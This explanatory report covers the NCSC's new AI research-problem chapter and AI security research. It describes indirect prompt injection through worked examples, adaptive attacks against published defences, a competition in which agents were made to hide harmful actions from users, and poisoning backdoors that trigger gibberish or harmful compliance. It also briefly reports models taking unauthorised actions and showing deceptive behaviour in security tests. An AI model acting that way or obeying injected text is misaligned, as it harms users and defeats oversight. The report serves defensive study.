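# The AI chapter in the UK National Cyber Security Centre's research problem book

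## The NCSC and its October 2026 announcement

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, keeps a research problem book, which is a published list of unsolved questions it wants researchers to work on, with its reasons for asking them. In October 2026 it announced a new chapter on artificial intelligence in a blog post, *Introducing a new AI chapter in the NCSC research problem book*, which was online by 22 October. Paul J and Brad A signed the post without full surnames, as GCHQ staff often do.

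They begin by claiming that "a revolution is underway at the intersection of AI and cyber security". They write that the latest frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is "re-writing what is possible for both cyber attackers and defenders". They also cite a warning that AI is increasing the pace and scale of cyber threats, from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

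This report's information about the new chapter comes from the opening of that announcement, not from the chapter's list of problems. The NCSC's many other publications on AI are not evidence of which topics the chapter includes. *The Sociotechnical Security Group Problem Book*, an earlier list from one of the NCSC's research teams, asked for ideas from academia, industry and other parts of government. The NCSC's *Researching the hard problems in hardware security* (2023) introduced another chapter of the book to which the AI chapter belongs, with the stated aim of inspiring research. The AI chapter presumably has much the same audience.

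### What the NCSC is

The NCSC began work in 2016. Its *Annual Review 2022* describes it as the UK's "technical authority for cyber security". It advises but does not regulate, so it cannot fine a company for ignoring its advice on how to secure a system.

Responding to the NCSC's 2025 annual review, Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, said the organisation was doing what it could within a "limited mandate". He cited its technical guidance, its promotion of Cyber Essentials (a certification scheme for basic protections) and its research into which security measures work. Meanwhile, the number of "highly significant" incidents, those with a serious impact on government, people or the economy, had risen by half in a year. A problem book suits an organisation with this sort of mandate because it can draw researchers towards a question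 without obliging anyone to answer it.

Advice sometimes becomes a formal standard. Grant Powell interviewed the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, identified only as Kate, for BCS, the UK's professional body for computing. She pointed to ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard that sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems. UK government departments did much to bring it about, with the NCSC's support. The NCSC had earlier published its *Principles for the Security of Machine Learning*, which Kate counts among the first guidance of its kind in the world.

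Another government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has most of the responsibility for testing the safety of advanced models. According to Kate, the NCSC works with it where their remits overlap, particularly on models with strong hacking abilities and on the robustness of guardrails, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. She acknowledged that a test environment always differs from real use, and that nobody can check every capability of an AI model the way engineers check conventional software. She concluded that designers should assume some failures will happen and build systems that contain the damage.

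### Flaws, fixes and agents

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to, such as read another customer's records. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes skill and time. An attacker may know that a web server mishandles certain requests and still need days to find a request that gives them control of the machine.

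A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. It protects only the machines that have it installed, and attackers learn from its release that the vulnerability exists. Once a vulnerability is public, defenders hurry to install the patch while attackers hurry to build an exploit and use it on those who haven't. Kate told Powell that the time between disclosure and exploitation was already shrinking and that AI will very probably shrink it further. She was especially concerned about critical national infrastructure, which includes utilities, transport and healthcare. Many of these organisations depend on industrial control systems that were not designed with security in mind.

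Frontier AI matters to this race because the models can find vulnerabilities themselves. That ability prompted NCSC New Zealand, a separate agency from the British NCSC, to publish *Frontier AI* (2026), a guide for network defenders.

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. For example, an ordinary chatbot can explain what to do about an unpaid invoice, while an agent with the right permissions can find the invoice in the mailbox, log in to the bank and pay it. The UK NCSC and its Five Eyes partners have written guidance on the security of agents, and CyberMaterial, a cyber security news site, lists among its concerns that agents may have far too much access to other systems and may behave unpredictably. Agents can also act faster than people can review their actions, so a mistake may spread before anyone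 sees it.

### Three meanings of "AI and cyber security"

The phrase covers three different subjects, and arguments about it go wrong when people slide from one to another.

AI can be the target of an attack. *AI Cybersecurity*, a research page from the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) at Oxford, describes AI systems as increasingly attractive to malicious actors as their use spreads. In the interview with Powell, Kate singled out the risk of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document, email or web page that an AI model later reads and follows. This can happen without the user doing anything wrong. She said the attack works because large language models do not fundamentally distinguish between the data they process and the instructions they receive.

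Attackers can also use AI as a tool, even if the victim doesn't use AI. Somebody who asks a model to find a flaw in a hospital's ten-year-old booking system is attacking conventional software. Making the model harder to trick would not help the hospital, which needs to patch the flaw.

The third subject is the use of AI in cyber defence. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* presents joint work with the NCSC on how defenders could use advanced models, for instance to harden systems and detect threats better. Kate added that the models could help defenders find vulnerabilities earlier and patch them. She also expects a divide between organisations that can adopt such tools and those that cannot, and called this the biggest emerging risk.

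Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, mentioned all three in remarks that DIGIT, a technology news site, quoted in its coverage of a 2025 NCSC threat assessment. He said AI was "expanding attack surfaces" (all the points where an intruder can try to get in). He also said it was speeding up malicious capabilities and offered a powerful opportunity for defence.

In practice the subjects overlap. Suppose a company sets an AI agent to watch its network and cut off any machine that looks compromised. This defensive tool has to read logs and messages, and an attacker can write text into some of them. If the agent follows that text, it may shut down healthy machines or leave an infected one alone. Kate told Powell that autonomous responses will be necessary where attacks move faster than people can react, but that relying on them too heavily creates new vulnerabilities and automation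 that attackers can exploit. Human approval helps only if the person approving an action understands it.

### How much the word "revolution" claims

The announcement's opening is bolder than some of the NCSC's other statements from the same year. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but expects it to increase the "speed, scale and efficiency" with which they work. Kate similarly told Powell that attackers were using AI mainly to go faster, and that the NCSC had not yet seen a material shift in the overall sophistication of attacks. She said some AI-generated attacks had even been clumsier than usual, and that defenders caught them quickly because the attackers lacked expertise.

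These statements can all be true. Attackers can cause much more harm without inventing anything if they can try a familiar technique on many more systems before the owners have installed the patch. A revolution in that sense would make attacks cheaper and faster.

It is less clear whether this "revolution" had reached victims by the autumn of 2026. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, an article for the news outlet The Record, recalled that in June the Five Eyes had expected frontier AI to transform cyber operations within months. By late September software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This is only weakly reassuring, because a successful intrusion can stay hidden for a long time. For attacks, though, "revolution" was then more a forecast than a description of recorded harm.

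## What a research problem book is

An entry in a research problem book usually has a question, an explanation of why it is hard and a reason for wanting the answer. Researchers choose their own methods. The NCSC writes in the introduction to its sociotechnical problem book that its aim is "not to prescribe the solution" but to share a purpose and direction for research.

Funding calls resemble problem books in that both describe a problem and invite outsiders to solve it, but a call offers a contract or a grant and has rules about who may apply. For example, HMGCC Co-Creation (2026), a scheme through which a UK government engineering centre works with outside organisations, answered bidders' questions about a call for a software tool. Organisations bidding together needed a single lead, which would sign the contract and pass payment on to the others. The tool had to run on a laptop rather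 than in the cloud. Someone who takes up a question from a problem book signs no contract, has no specification to meet and receives no payment.

The NCSC also has a programme for young companies, NCSC For Startups, which is closer to a funding call. Plexal, the innovation company that supports the programme, invites startups to apply to work on named challenges (*NCSC For Startups*). Those accepted get help with marketing, commercialisation and industry contacts.

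Standards and security guidance come later than a problem book, because both depend on somebody already knowing what works. A developer can meet or fail to meet the requirements of a standard such as ETSI EN 304 223, while guidance is only advice. If nobody knows how to check a model for a certain kind of tampering, a standard can't usefully require the check, and how to do it is a question for a problem book.

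A body of knowledge records what a field has already worked out. The UK's example is the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), published in November 2019. Its *Hardware Security* chapter covers how to put cryptographic algorithms onto chips efficiently, how attackers extract secrets by physically attacking a chip, and how to generate random numbers. A student could learn the subject from it. A problem book is more useful to someone who has done that reading and wants to know what the field hasn't worked out. The two can also inform each other. For example, one of the Ministry of Defence's research problems, discussed below, is to work out which parts of CyBOK matter for military projects.

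### How the NCSC's book developed

The NCSC published its research problem book on 27 March 2020. According to the timeline in the NCSC's *2020 Annual Review*, the purpose was to "shed light on some of the kinds of research problems" that the NCSC was working on. This purpose is quite modest, since it lets outsiders see what the organisation's own staff find difficult but doesn't directly ask anyone for help.

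The NCSC described the hardware chapter of 21 June 2023 more ambitiously. In a one-line summary, reposted among the news items in ADJ Fire and Security's *Landing at the NCSC (glad I brought my towel)*, it called this the next chapter of the book and said it "aims to inspire research on the biggest impact topics in hardware cyber security". Two months later, the NCSC published another blog post on the book, *A problem shared is . . . in the problem research book* (2023), whose title also suggests an appeal to outsiders. The AI chapter of October 2026 continues the practice of adding one subject at a time to the book.

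The NCSC seems to have used the book internally as well. Brijesh Dongol and Azalea Raad, who wrote a problem book for researchers in software verification, describe the NCSC's as a "high-level tool to discuss relevant topics within the organisation". If so, the book can be useful to the NCSC even if no university takes up its questions, because writing down a problem can help colleagues agree on what it is.

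The NCSC's Sociotechnical Security Group wrote a separate book. "Sociotechnical" here means that the group studies people, processes and technology together, on the view that security often fails where they meet. The book is undated, but it cites a survey from 2020. It has nine problems:

1. communicating cyber security risk
2. working with cyber security data
3. improving resilience
4. developing culture
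5. dealing with complexity
6. making security usable
7. managing uncertainty
8. supporting the wider public
9. optimising incentives

Most of these problems would make sense to a manager with no technical training. In the problem on usability, for example, the group observes that people behave insecurely when technology gets in the way of their jobs, and it wants engineers to design systems in which the secure way of working is also the easy one. Psychologists could contribute to this as much as computer scientists, and the group says it wants diverse and multidisciplinary approaches.

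### Problem 7, taken apart

The seventh problem is the closest of the nine to the new chapter's subject. It is "How can we reason effectively about cyber risk in conditions of uncertainty?"

A company can estimate its risk from stolen laptops with little uncertainty by looking at how many it lost in each of the past ten years and what each loss cost. It has no such record for an AI agent it installed last month. Even if it did, the supplier might update the model next week and change how the agent behaves. The NCSC writes of "high or even irreducible uncertainty", meaning that in some cases collecting more data will not help enough.

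Most entries in the book explain their question under the heading "Summary", though Problem 7 omits the heading. Its explanation describes AI as an area that particularly needs new approaches to risk and governance, and divides the main question into smaller ones. These are how people can gain confidence in the decisions they make today about the design and security of complex new technologies, how they can trust "intelligent technologies" whose decision processes are emergent (nobody wrote them down as rules), and how they can stop assuming that the future will be like the past. An engineer might start with the question about design, and a psychologist with the one about assumptions.

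"Importance to NCSC" then gives the NCSC's reason for asking. More and more organisations want its guidance on managing cyber risk and assuring new technologies (gathering good evidence that they are secure enough to use). Researchers can see from this who would use their work. A mathematical treatment of uncertainty might answer the question as worded, but it would be of little use to the NCSC if no security manager could apply it.

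The entry doesn't specify what would count as an answer. A reasonable reading is that it would be a method that organisations can use before they have any history of incidents, and that leads to better decisions than their usual practice. Suppose hospitals are deciding how far to let an AI agent read referral letters and book appointments. Researchers could give the new method to a dozen hospital security teams, let another dozen work as they normally do, and then hire specialists to attack the systems each group designed. If the attacks did less damage to the first group's systems, that would be some evidence that the method works. If there was no difference, the result would still be useful, because the NCSC could avoid recommending a method that only adds paperwork.

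Work in this area has been more exploratory. The Research Institute for Sociotechnical Cyber Security (RISCS) is an academic institute that works closely with the NCSC. Its *Annual Report 2020* describes a research theme on "anticipation and prospection", led by Genevieve Liveley, who applies the study of narrative to thinking about the future. She and her NCSC counterpart, Anna G, held workshops with experts and ran a book club on novels, comics and films about the future of cyber security.

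The report includes a case study from CyberSmart, a company that sells security services to small businesses. Its staff collected events and trends that might affect trust in digital society over the next two to five years. They turned these into four scenarios, which they checked against published evidence and discussed with Anna G. and Liveley. Lauren Katalinich of CyberSmart wrote that the process helped expose people's assumptions about the future. The case study is relevant to the last of Problem 7's smaller questions and suggests that a growing company can find time for such an exercise. However, it is only the company's own account and contains no evidence about whether CyberSmart's later security decisions were any better.

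Some problems give researchers a clearer idea of what to deliver. For the problem on data, the NCSC says it should be able to provide examples of good datasets, along with their uses and limitations.

An entry in the main research problem book, labelled CC2, is more specific still. *Can ChatGPT solve NCSC's hard problems?* (timb-machine, 2026), posted on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2026, includes a copy of it. The problem is how to make assessments of a system's security "more data driven". The NCSC has a small number of experts who review system designs, and it expects demand for them always to exceed supply. These experts also cannot know every threat in depth, because attackers keep changing their methods.

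CC2 divides the work into seven strands. One is to find an objective measure of how hard it is to discover vulnerabilities in a piece of software. The absence of known vulnerabilities is weak evidence of security, since it may mean that nobody has looked. The reason for the research comes from Carolyn A, the NCSC's chief engineer, who helps defend the organisation's own technology and has to rely largely on judgement. Carolyn A would ideally like tools that automatically warn when attackers' methods have changed and particular systems are now at risk. Researchers could build such a tool and test whether its warnings are right.

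The GitHub user then asked the chatbot for a solution. It suggested modelling computer systems as graphs, encoding attackers' techniques in a standard form and calculating the probability of a break-in. It also called measuring how well each defence works "currently the weakest link". That measurement is a large part of what the NCSC is asking for, but the reply contained no data on it. The reply was a plausible and useful research plan, but it did not solve the problem.

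### Two books for other readers

*Verified Trustworthy Software Systems Problem Book 2024* (Dongol and Raad, 2024) is for a more specialised audience. It covers verification, which means using mathematical methods to show that software does what its specification says. The book belongs to VeTSS, one of the research institutes associated with the NCSC, and is for readers in academia, industry and government. Dongol and Raad want it to help build a community of researchers who care about the same problems. They call it a living document and invite the community to send corrections.

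It goes into much more technical detail than the sociotechnical book. It has six themes: specification, resilience, security protocols, software systems, support for programmers, and the robustness of proofs. The themes come with example topics and research questions. One question under resilience is how to verify the AI components of a system that must withstand and recover from failures and attacks. AI has no theme of its own because Dongol and Raad regard it as relevant to all six.

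They also supply a nine-level scale for measuring progress in the maturity of a verification technique. At level 1, researchers are still working out the principles of a proof. At level 5, they can verify isolated examples of industrial strength under laboratory conditions, and at level 9 they can keep the proofs up to date for a system in everyday use. A team can say that its project would take a technique from level 3 to level 5, and other people can check afterwards whether it did. Problem 7 has no equivalent scale, and it is hard to imagine one for a subject as loose as reasoning about the future.

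The Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design Problem Book* (2025) is meant for companies as well as academics. "Secure by design" means considering security from the start of a project and throughout its life, instead of adding it at the end. The ministry says it has neither the capacity nor the expertise to investigate all the problems itself, and that investigation can begin only if people know what the problems are. It expects academic research to answer some of them, and new products and services to solve others.

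The book contains four research problems, each with three narrower challenges. The ministry wants to know how to train people in the approach, how to apply it when information is unevenly spread, how to bring it into the earliest stages of buying equipment, and how to keep it going for equipment that stays in service for decades. One challenge is how suppliers could convince the ministry that their products are secure without disclosing what they consider sensitive. The evidence may contain trade secrets, or export restrictions may prevent suppliers from sharing it.

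Secrecy also limits what the ministry can share. It says it sometimes cannot openly disclose the background to a problem, and that telling suppliers about certain threats could help adversaries. Researchers may therefore have to work on a general version of a problem without seeing the case that prompted it. The NCSC is part of an intelligence agency, so it presumably faces much the same constraint.

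### Whether such lists change what researchers study

RISCS provides the most direct evidence of how a problem book is used. During 2020 it organised its research into themes that its director, Madeline Carr, said "map onto" the NCSC's sociotechnical book. It linked all its past and existing projects to four themes: leadership and culture, cybercrime, secure software development, and digital responsibility. Carr wrote that the mapping let the institute see where its research was contributing and where there were gaps. RISCS also added the theme on anticipation. By the end of 2021 it had added two more, on international dimensions and the quantification of cyber risk, bringing the total to seven, according to RISCS's *Annual Report 2021* (2023).

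This shows that an institute used the book to take stock of its work, but it is weaker evidence that the book changed that work. The mapping cannot have prompted projects that were already finished. RISCS had explored anticipation in a 2019 workshop, so its interest in the subject may well predate the book. RISCS was also hardly an independent reader, because Helen L was technical director of both RISCS and the NCSC group that wrote the book. Her view of what mattered could have shaped both lists.

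In 2020 RISCS funded five projects on the economics of cyber security and the incentives behind it. Carr attributes them to work that RISCS had done in 2019, followed by an open funding call. Their subject is close to the ninth problem in the sociotechnical book, but a project can match an entry in a problem book without having come from it. Better evidence of a book's influence would be a grant, project or paper whose authors say they began with a particular entry. RISCS's report for 2020 describes many projects and doesn't trace any of them to a numbered problem.

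Its report for 2021 has a clearer example of government and researchers setting questions that somebody then studied. RISCS held four workshops, which it called policy sandpits, because academic questions often fail to match what policymakers want to know. Even when they do match, the findings may arrive too late or in a form that officials can't easily use. The 80 participants included 40 researchers and 24 officials from eight government bodies. One group chose questions about the UK's survey data on cyber security, early-career researchers investigated them, and the findings went back to officials at another workshop in March 2022. This went well beyond publishing a list, since officials and researchers chose the questions together and particular people took them on.

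In the United States, the InfoSec Research Council sponsored similar lists of hard problems in 1995 and 2005. Federal agencies that funded cyber security research had set up the council. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) reports that many of those problems remain unsolved, in theory or in practice, and sets out a new list of ten, including AI. The old lists may still have been useful, because the council chose problems that were hard, and a problem can attract years of good research without being solved. The National Academies also blame weak incentives and the difficulty of measuring security, neither of which a list can fix. Still, the agencies behind the older lists had money to spend on research, and the NCSC should not expect a list to do better without such funding.

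The main objection to problem books is that a question with no budget or deadline gives researchers little reason to change direction. They need salaries, equipment and access to data, so they tend to choose work that has funding. The Ministry of Defence gives some support to this view in its own problem book. It says researchers have had good reasons to avoid the security of design: results are hard to generalise beyond an experiment, qualified people to study are hard to recruit, and the processes of the ministry and its suppliers are hard to access. It calls the UK's present capability for work on its problems "weak". Publishing the questions does nothing to remove these obstacles, although one of the ministry's challenges is how to build the research capability it lacks.

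Other problem lists have more formal organisation behind them. *C3E Challenge Problems* (Wolf and Goff, 2024) describes a US workshop series that has set problems on particular topics since 2012, including ransomware in 2016 and 2017. One stated aim is for researchers to publish papers on the problem. Organisers can count those papers, which is a much easier test of influence than any available for an open-ended book.

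Defenders of problem books reply that a list can help researchers get money from other funders. Dongol and Raad say that researchers may use theirs to make a case to funding bodies. An applicant who wants to verify AI components could cite the book as evidence that other specialists consider the problem important. RISCS's *Problem Page* is a shorter list of urgent problems proposed by people the institute works with, and one of its four themes covers future risks and includes AI. It says that, with research funding under pressure, researchers increasingly need to show that their work fits important national challenges.

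This reply is plausible, but RISCS and VeTSS say only how researchers could use the lists. It would take funders' records to show whether proposals that cite a problem book do better than similar proposals that don't. The link to funding is firmer where the organisation that wrote the list also helps to judge the applications. For example, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre lists, as one use of its *2019-2022 NCSC Research Agenda*, assessing research proposals submitted to calls in which the centre is involved, so applicants to those calls have an obvious reason to read the agenda before applying.

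Using a list in this way may disadvantage good ideas that its authors did not think of. Dongol and Raad warn that their book is certainly incomplete and that nobody should use it as a set of criteria in the long term. The risk is greater in a fast-changing subject, where a list can be out of date before the projects it inspired have finished.

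## AI systems as targets of attack

AI security changes quickly, but two of its central problems have stayed much the same because they come from how AI models work. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit rules, and when it misbehaves they can usually find the faulty rule and correct it. Developers instead train a large language model by having a computer adjust billions of numbers until the model is good at predicting text, and the model's behaviour comes from that training. Someone who can tamper with the training text, an attack called data poisoning, may therefore be able to change the model's behaviour.

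The other problem is prompt injection, in which a model follows an instruction that an outsider put in something it reads. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents reach the model as a single stream of text.

AI systems also have the weaknesses of other software, since they run on servers that need passwords and patches. An attacker will presumably use whichever is easier, poisoning the data or compromising the system. GCSCC's *AI Security*, which describes the Oxford centre's research, puts both under one heading.

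### An email that contains an instruction

Suppose an office worker asks an AI agent every morning to summarise the emails that arrived overnight. The program that runs the agent combines the developer's standing instructions, the worker's request and the full text of those emails into one prompt.

One of the emails is from a garden centre. Below the spring offers, the garden centre asks any AI assistant reading the message to end its summary by recommending the tulips. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each one from all the text so far. That text includes both the worker's request and the garden centre's, and the model may act on both. If it does, the summary ends with praise for the tulips, and the worker has no reason to suspect the garden centre is behind it.

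This does little harm, because the agent can only write a summary. If it could also forward messages, the same method might get it to send a confidential contract to a stranger. In a December 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, advises designers to assume that an attacker who can influence the model could do anything that direct access to its tools would allow. In the post's example, a recruitment system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

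### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Many security specialists compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. Suppose a library's website lets visitors search by author, and a careless programmer builds each command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does, and may be able to read or alter the whole database.

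The remedy is a parameterised query. The programmer gives the database a fixed command with a gap in it and supplies the author's name separately. The database treats whatever goes into the gap as a name, even if it looks like a command, so a visitor who types a command only searches for an author who doesn't exist.

David C argues that language models have no equivalent of this gap, because inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can put labels around the emails, train the model to prioritise the developer's instructions, or try to detect injections before the model reads them. All of these add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't make one. David C concludes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

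This argument is about guarantees, and it doesn't settle how rare successful attacks could become. People also receive instructions and information in the same language, and most can tell their manager's request from one in a leaflet. A model might learn to do this very reliably. But an attacker can keep rewording a message until something works, whereas no rewording gets past a parameterised query. For this reason, David C is especially doubtful about filters that block known phrases, and warns buyers about any product whose seller says it can "stop" prompt injection.

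According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on SQL and few had protection. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now putting generative AI into most of their applications, and a similar wave of breaches could follow. It might last longer, since developers had a complete remedy for SQL injection and only needed to adopt it.

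### Limiting the damage

David C recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a program is a confused deputy if someone who lacks its permissions tricks it into using them on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix this in ordinary software, but David C thinks they can only reduce its likelihood and impact in a language model. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use of a language model.

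On this view, the most important safeguards are ordinary software that restricts what the agent can do, whatever the model writes. David C calls a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. Some of the same researchers then worked with Beurer-Kellner on a paper that describes different designs for different uses. David C also likes a simple rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads something from another party, its permissions should drop to that party's.

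Under this rule, the office worker's agent cannot forward the worker's messages while it is reading the garden centre's email, because the garden centre has no right to forward them. Even if a hidden request in the email led the model to try to forward a contract, the attempt would fail. Kate mentioned a similar idea, separating agents by privilege level, in the interview that Powell published as *Securing the age of AI*.

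The rule has two weaknesses. It doesn't protect the summary. Writing the summary is the agent's job, so the agent could still praise the tulips or leave out an important message. The rule also prevents some of the tasks that make agents attractive. A worker might want the agent to read a supplier's invoice and pay it, but the supplier has no right to make payments from the worker's account, so an agent that strictly follows the rule can't pay the invoice. The designer could have the worker approve the payment, which is safer but saves the worker less time.

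### How well defences hold up

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that published claims about defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's own rules) were too optimistic. It tested 12 defences, most of which had stopped almost all attacks according to their developers. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

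The gap came largely from how the developers had tested their defences. Many had used a fixed set of old attacks, and a defence can do well against those without being any harder for a new attacker to beat. Microsoft's Spotlighting, one of the 12 defences, is a technique David C mentions as a way to make injection harder. It marks off parts of the prompt so that the model can separate trusted text from untrusted text. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, standard attacks succeeded against some defences of this type as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded against Spotlighting more than 95% of the time.

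These attackers had generous computing resources, and Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail but did not try to measure how much effort a criminal would need. The defences they describe try to stop the model from being fooled, using methods that range from extra wording in the prompt to further training. The failure of these defences is therefore no evidence against designs that restrict what a fooled model can do, and if anything makes such designs look more necessary.

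A public competition gives a better idea of how often attacks on agents succeed. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran it with AISI and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email, agents that write code, and agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard.

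In most scenarios the attacker had to make the agent carry out a particular harmful action and give the user no sign of it in its final reply. For example, when a user asks whether there are any urgent emails, the attacker tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the answer. A user who sees only the answer cannot tell that anything is missing. The agent's full record of actions might show it, but Dziemian and colleagues note that such records are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

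Every model failed some of the time, and about 3% of attempts succeeded (8,648). The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all. The gap between models suggests that developers can do a good deal to make successful attacks rarer. The comparison is not exact, because most of the models ran without their usual step of reasoning before answering, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used it.

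Even 0.5% is a high rate if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the number of successes in the competition grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked. But repeated attempts give defenders a chance to notice. David C recommends logging an agent's activity because an attacker will probably need to refine an attack and may cause failed actions along the way.

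Real attackers would usually have a harder task than the participants, who could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to provoke. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks. They did not study attackers who adapt to the agent's replies.

The models in the study were current in late 2025, so its figures are weak evidence about the best models of December 2026. Gray Swan has repeated the competition with newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the AI model Beam, lists further rounds up to August 2026. It also announces a three-week contest with large prizes for prompt injections that work against agents as customers use them. The results should show whether attacks still work when an agent has a commercial product's protections.

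### Poisoned training data

Prompt injection affects a model in use, and developers can block an attack once they know about it. Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, and can be harder to notice. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could plant documents that give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the phrase, so they would probably miss the backdoor.

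Researchers had generally assumed that to poison a model, an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of its training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so on this assumption they would be much harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of them work at AISI, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

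They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At each size, they trained models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. At the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. They repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

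Training on the poisoned documents made the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. This backdoor is fairly harmless and easy to measure by comparing the model's text with and without the trigger. The researchers compared perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had clearly deteriorated.

At every model size, the attack worked with 250 documents but not with 100. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The attack worked about equally well on the largest and smallest models, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If the attack had required 0.1%, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

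Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a model on selected examples of how to behave. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

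After a model has learned from the web, developers train it further to make it helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor would survive this, so their result doesn't show that anybody can corrupt a commercial chatbot with 250 web pages. In the German experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Their largest model was also far smaller than frontier models, and the backdoors were simple. Teaching an agent to leak files only in particular circumstances might take many more examples. The study does remove one reason for complacency, the idea that the sheer quantity of clean data protects a large model.

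Defenders have an advantage against poisoning that they lack against prompt injection. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. To use this advantage, developers need to know where their data came from. Kate told Powell that there is no global consensus on how to record, verify and share this information. This also matters to organisations that buy AI, because they must trust the data that somebody else used for training or fine-tuning.

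There is less evidence of poisoning in practice. Kate said most recent incidents described as attacks on the AI supply chain were conventional software compromises by attackers who exploited enthusiasm for AI and poor security. A backdoor is meant to stay hidden, so the lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring. Still, a company with limited time would do better to check the software it downloads than to search its models for triggers.

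### The NCSC's advice, from principles to agents

The NCSC warned about manipulated training data well before this study. In the speech *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*, Cameron (2023), then the NCSC's chief executive, said that attackers could exploit the unintended behaviour such data causes in a model. The NCSC had by then published its security principles for machine learning and some guidance on language models. Cameron compared the moment to the 1990s, when people expected the internet to be benign and gave little thought to security. She wanted AI developers to build security in from the start, because adding it years later had not worked well for the internet.

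Her other main example of a risk was staff pasting confidential information into a chatbot. With agents, organisations also have to worry about what a system might do. In May 2026 the NCSC and its Five Eyes partners published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It suggests considering other ways of dealing with repetitive tasks, including dropping those of little value, before giving them to an agent. Earlier NCSC advice, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, was that an agent whose actions an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain is "not ready for deployment".

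The NCSC became more specific in August. That summer, as Martin reported, models from four companies had reached real systems during security tests. On 4 August the NCSC said in a statement on such incidents that models had taken unauthorised actions and shown human-like deceptive behaviour, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*. It issued interim advice on 20 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

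The advice starts with how much autonomy an agent needs. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, describes a range from agents that only make suggestions to agents that make decisions in live systems with little human involvement. Organisations should decide where a task falls in this range and how much risk they will accept before they choose controls. They should also write down any "red lines" that the agent must not cross.

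Clear instructions help, but the NCSC says that organisations should not rely on them alone. An agent may interpret its goal too literally. It may also lose track of an important restriction during a long task because the software shortens earlier text to make room for more, so the NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions. It also considers the safeguards that come with a model insufficient for higher-risk uses.

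Most of the other measures work whether or not the model behaves:

- **Isolation.** The agent should always run in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can reach. Network connections should be off by default, with exceptions only for what the task needs. The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, from unlimited access to none at all, with the model itself running locally.
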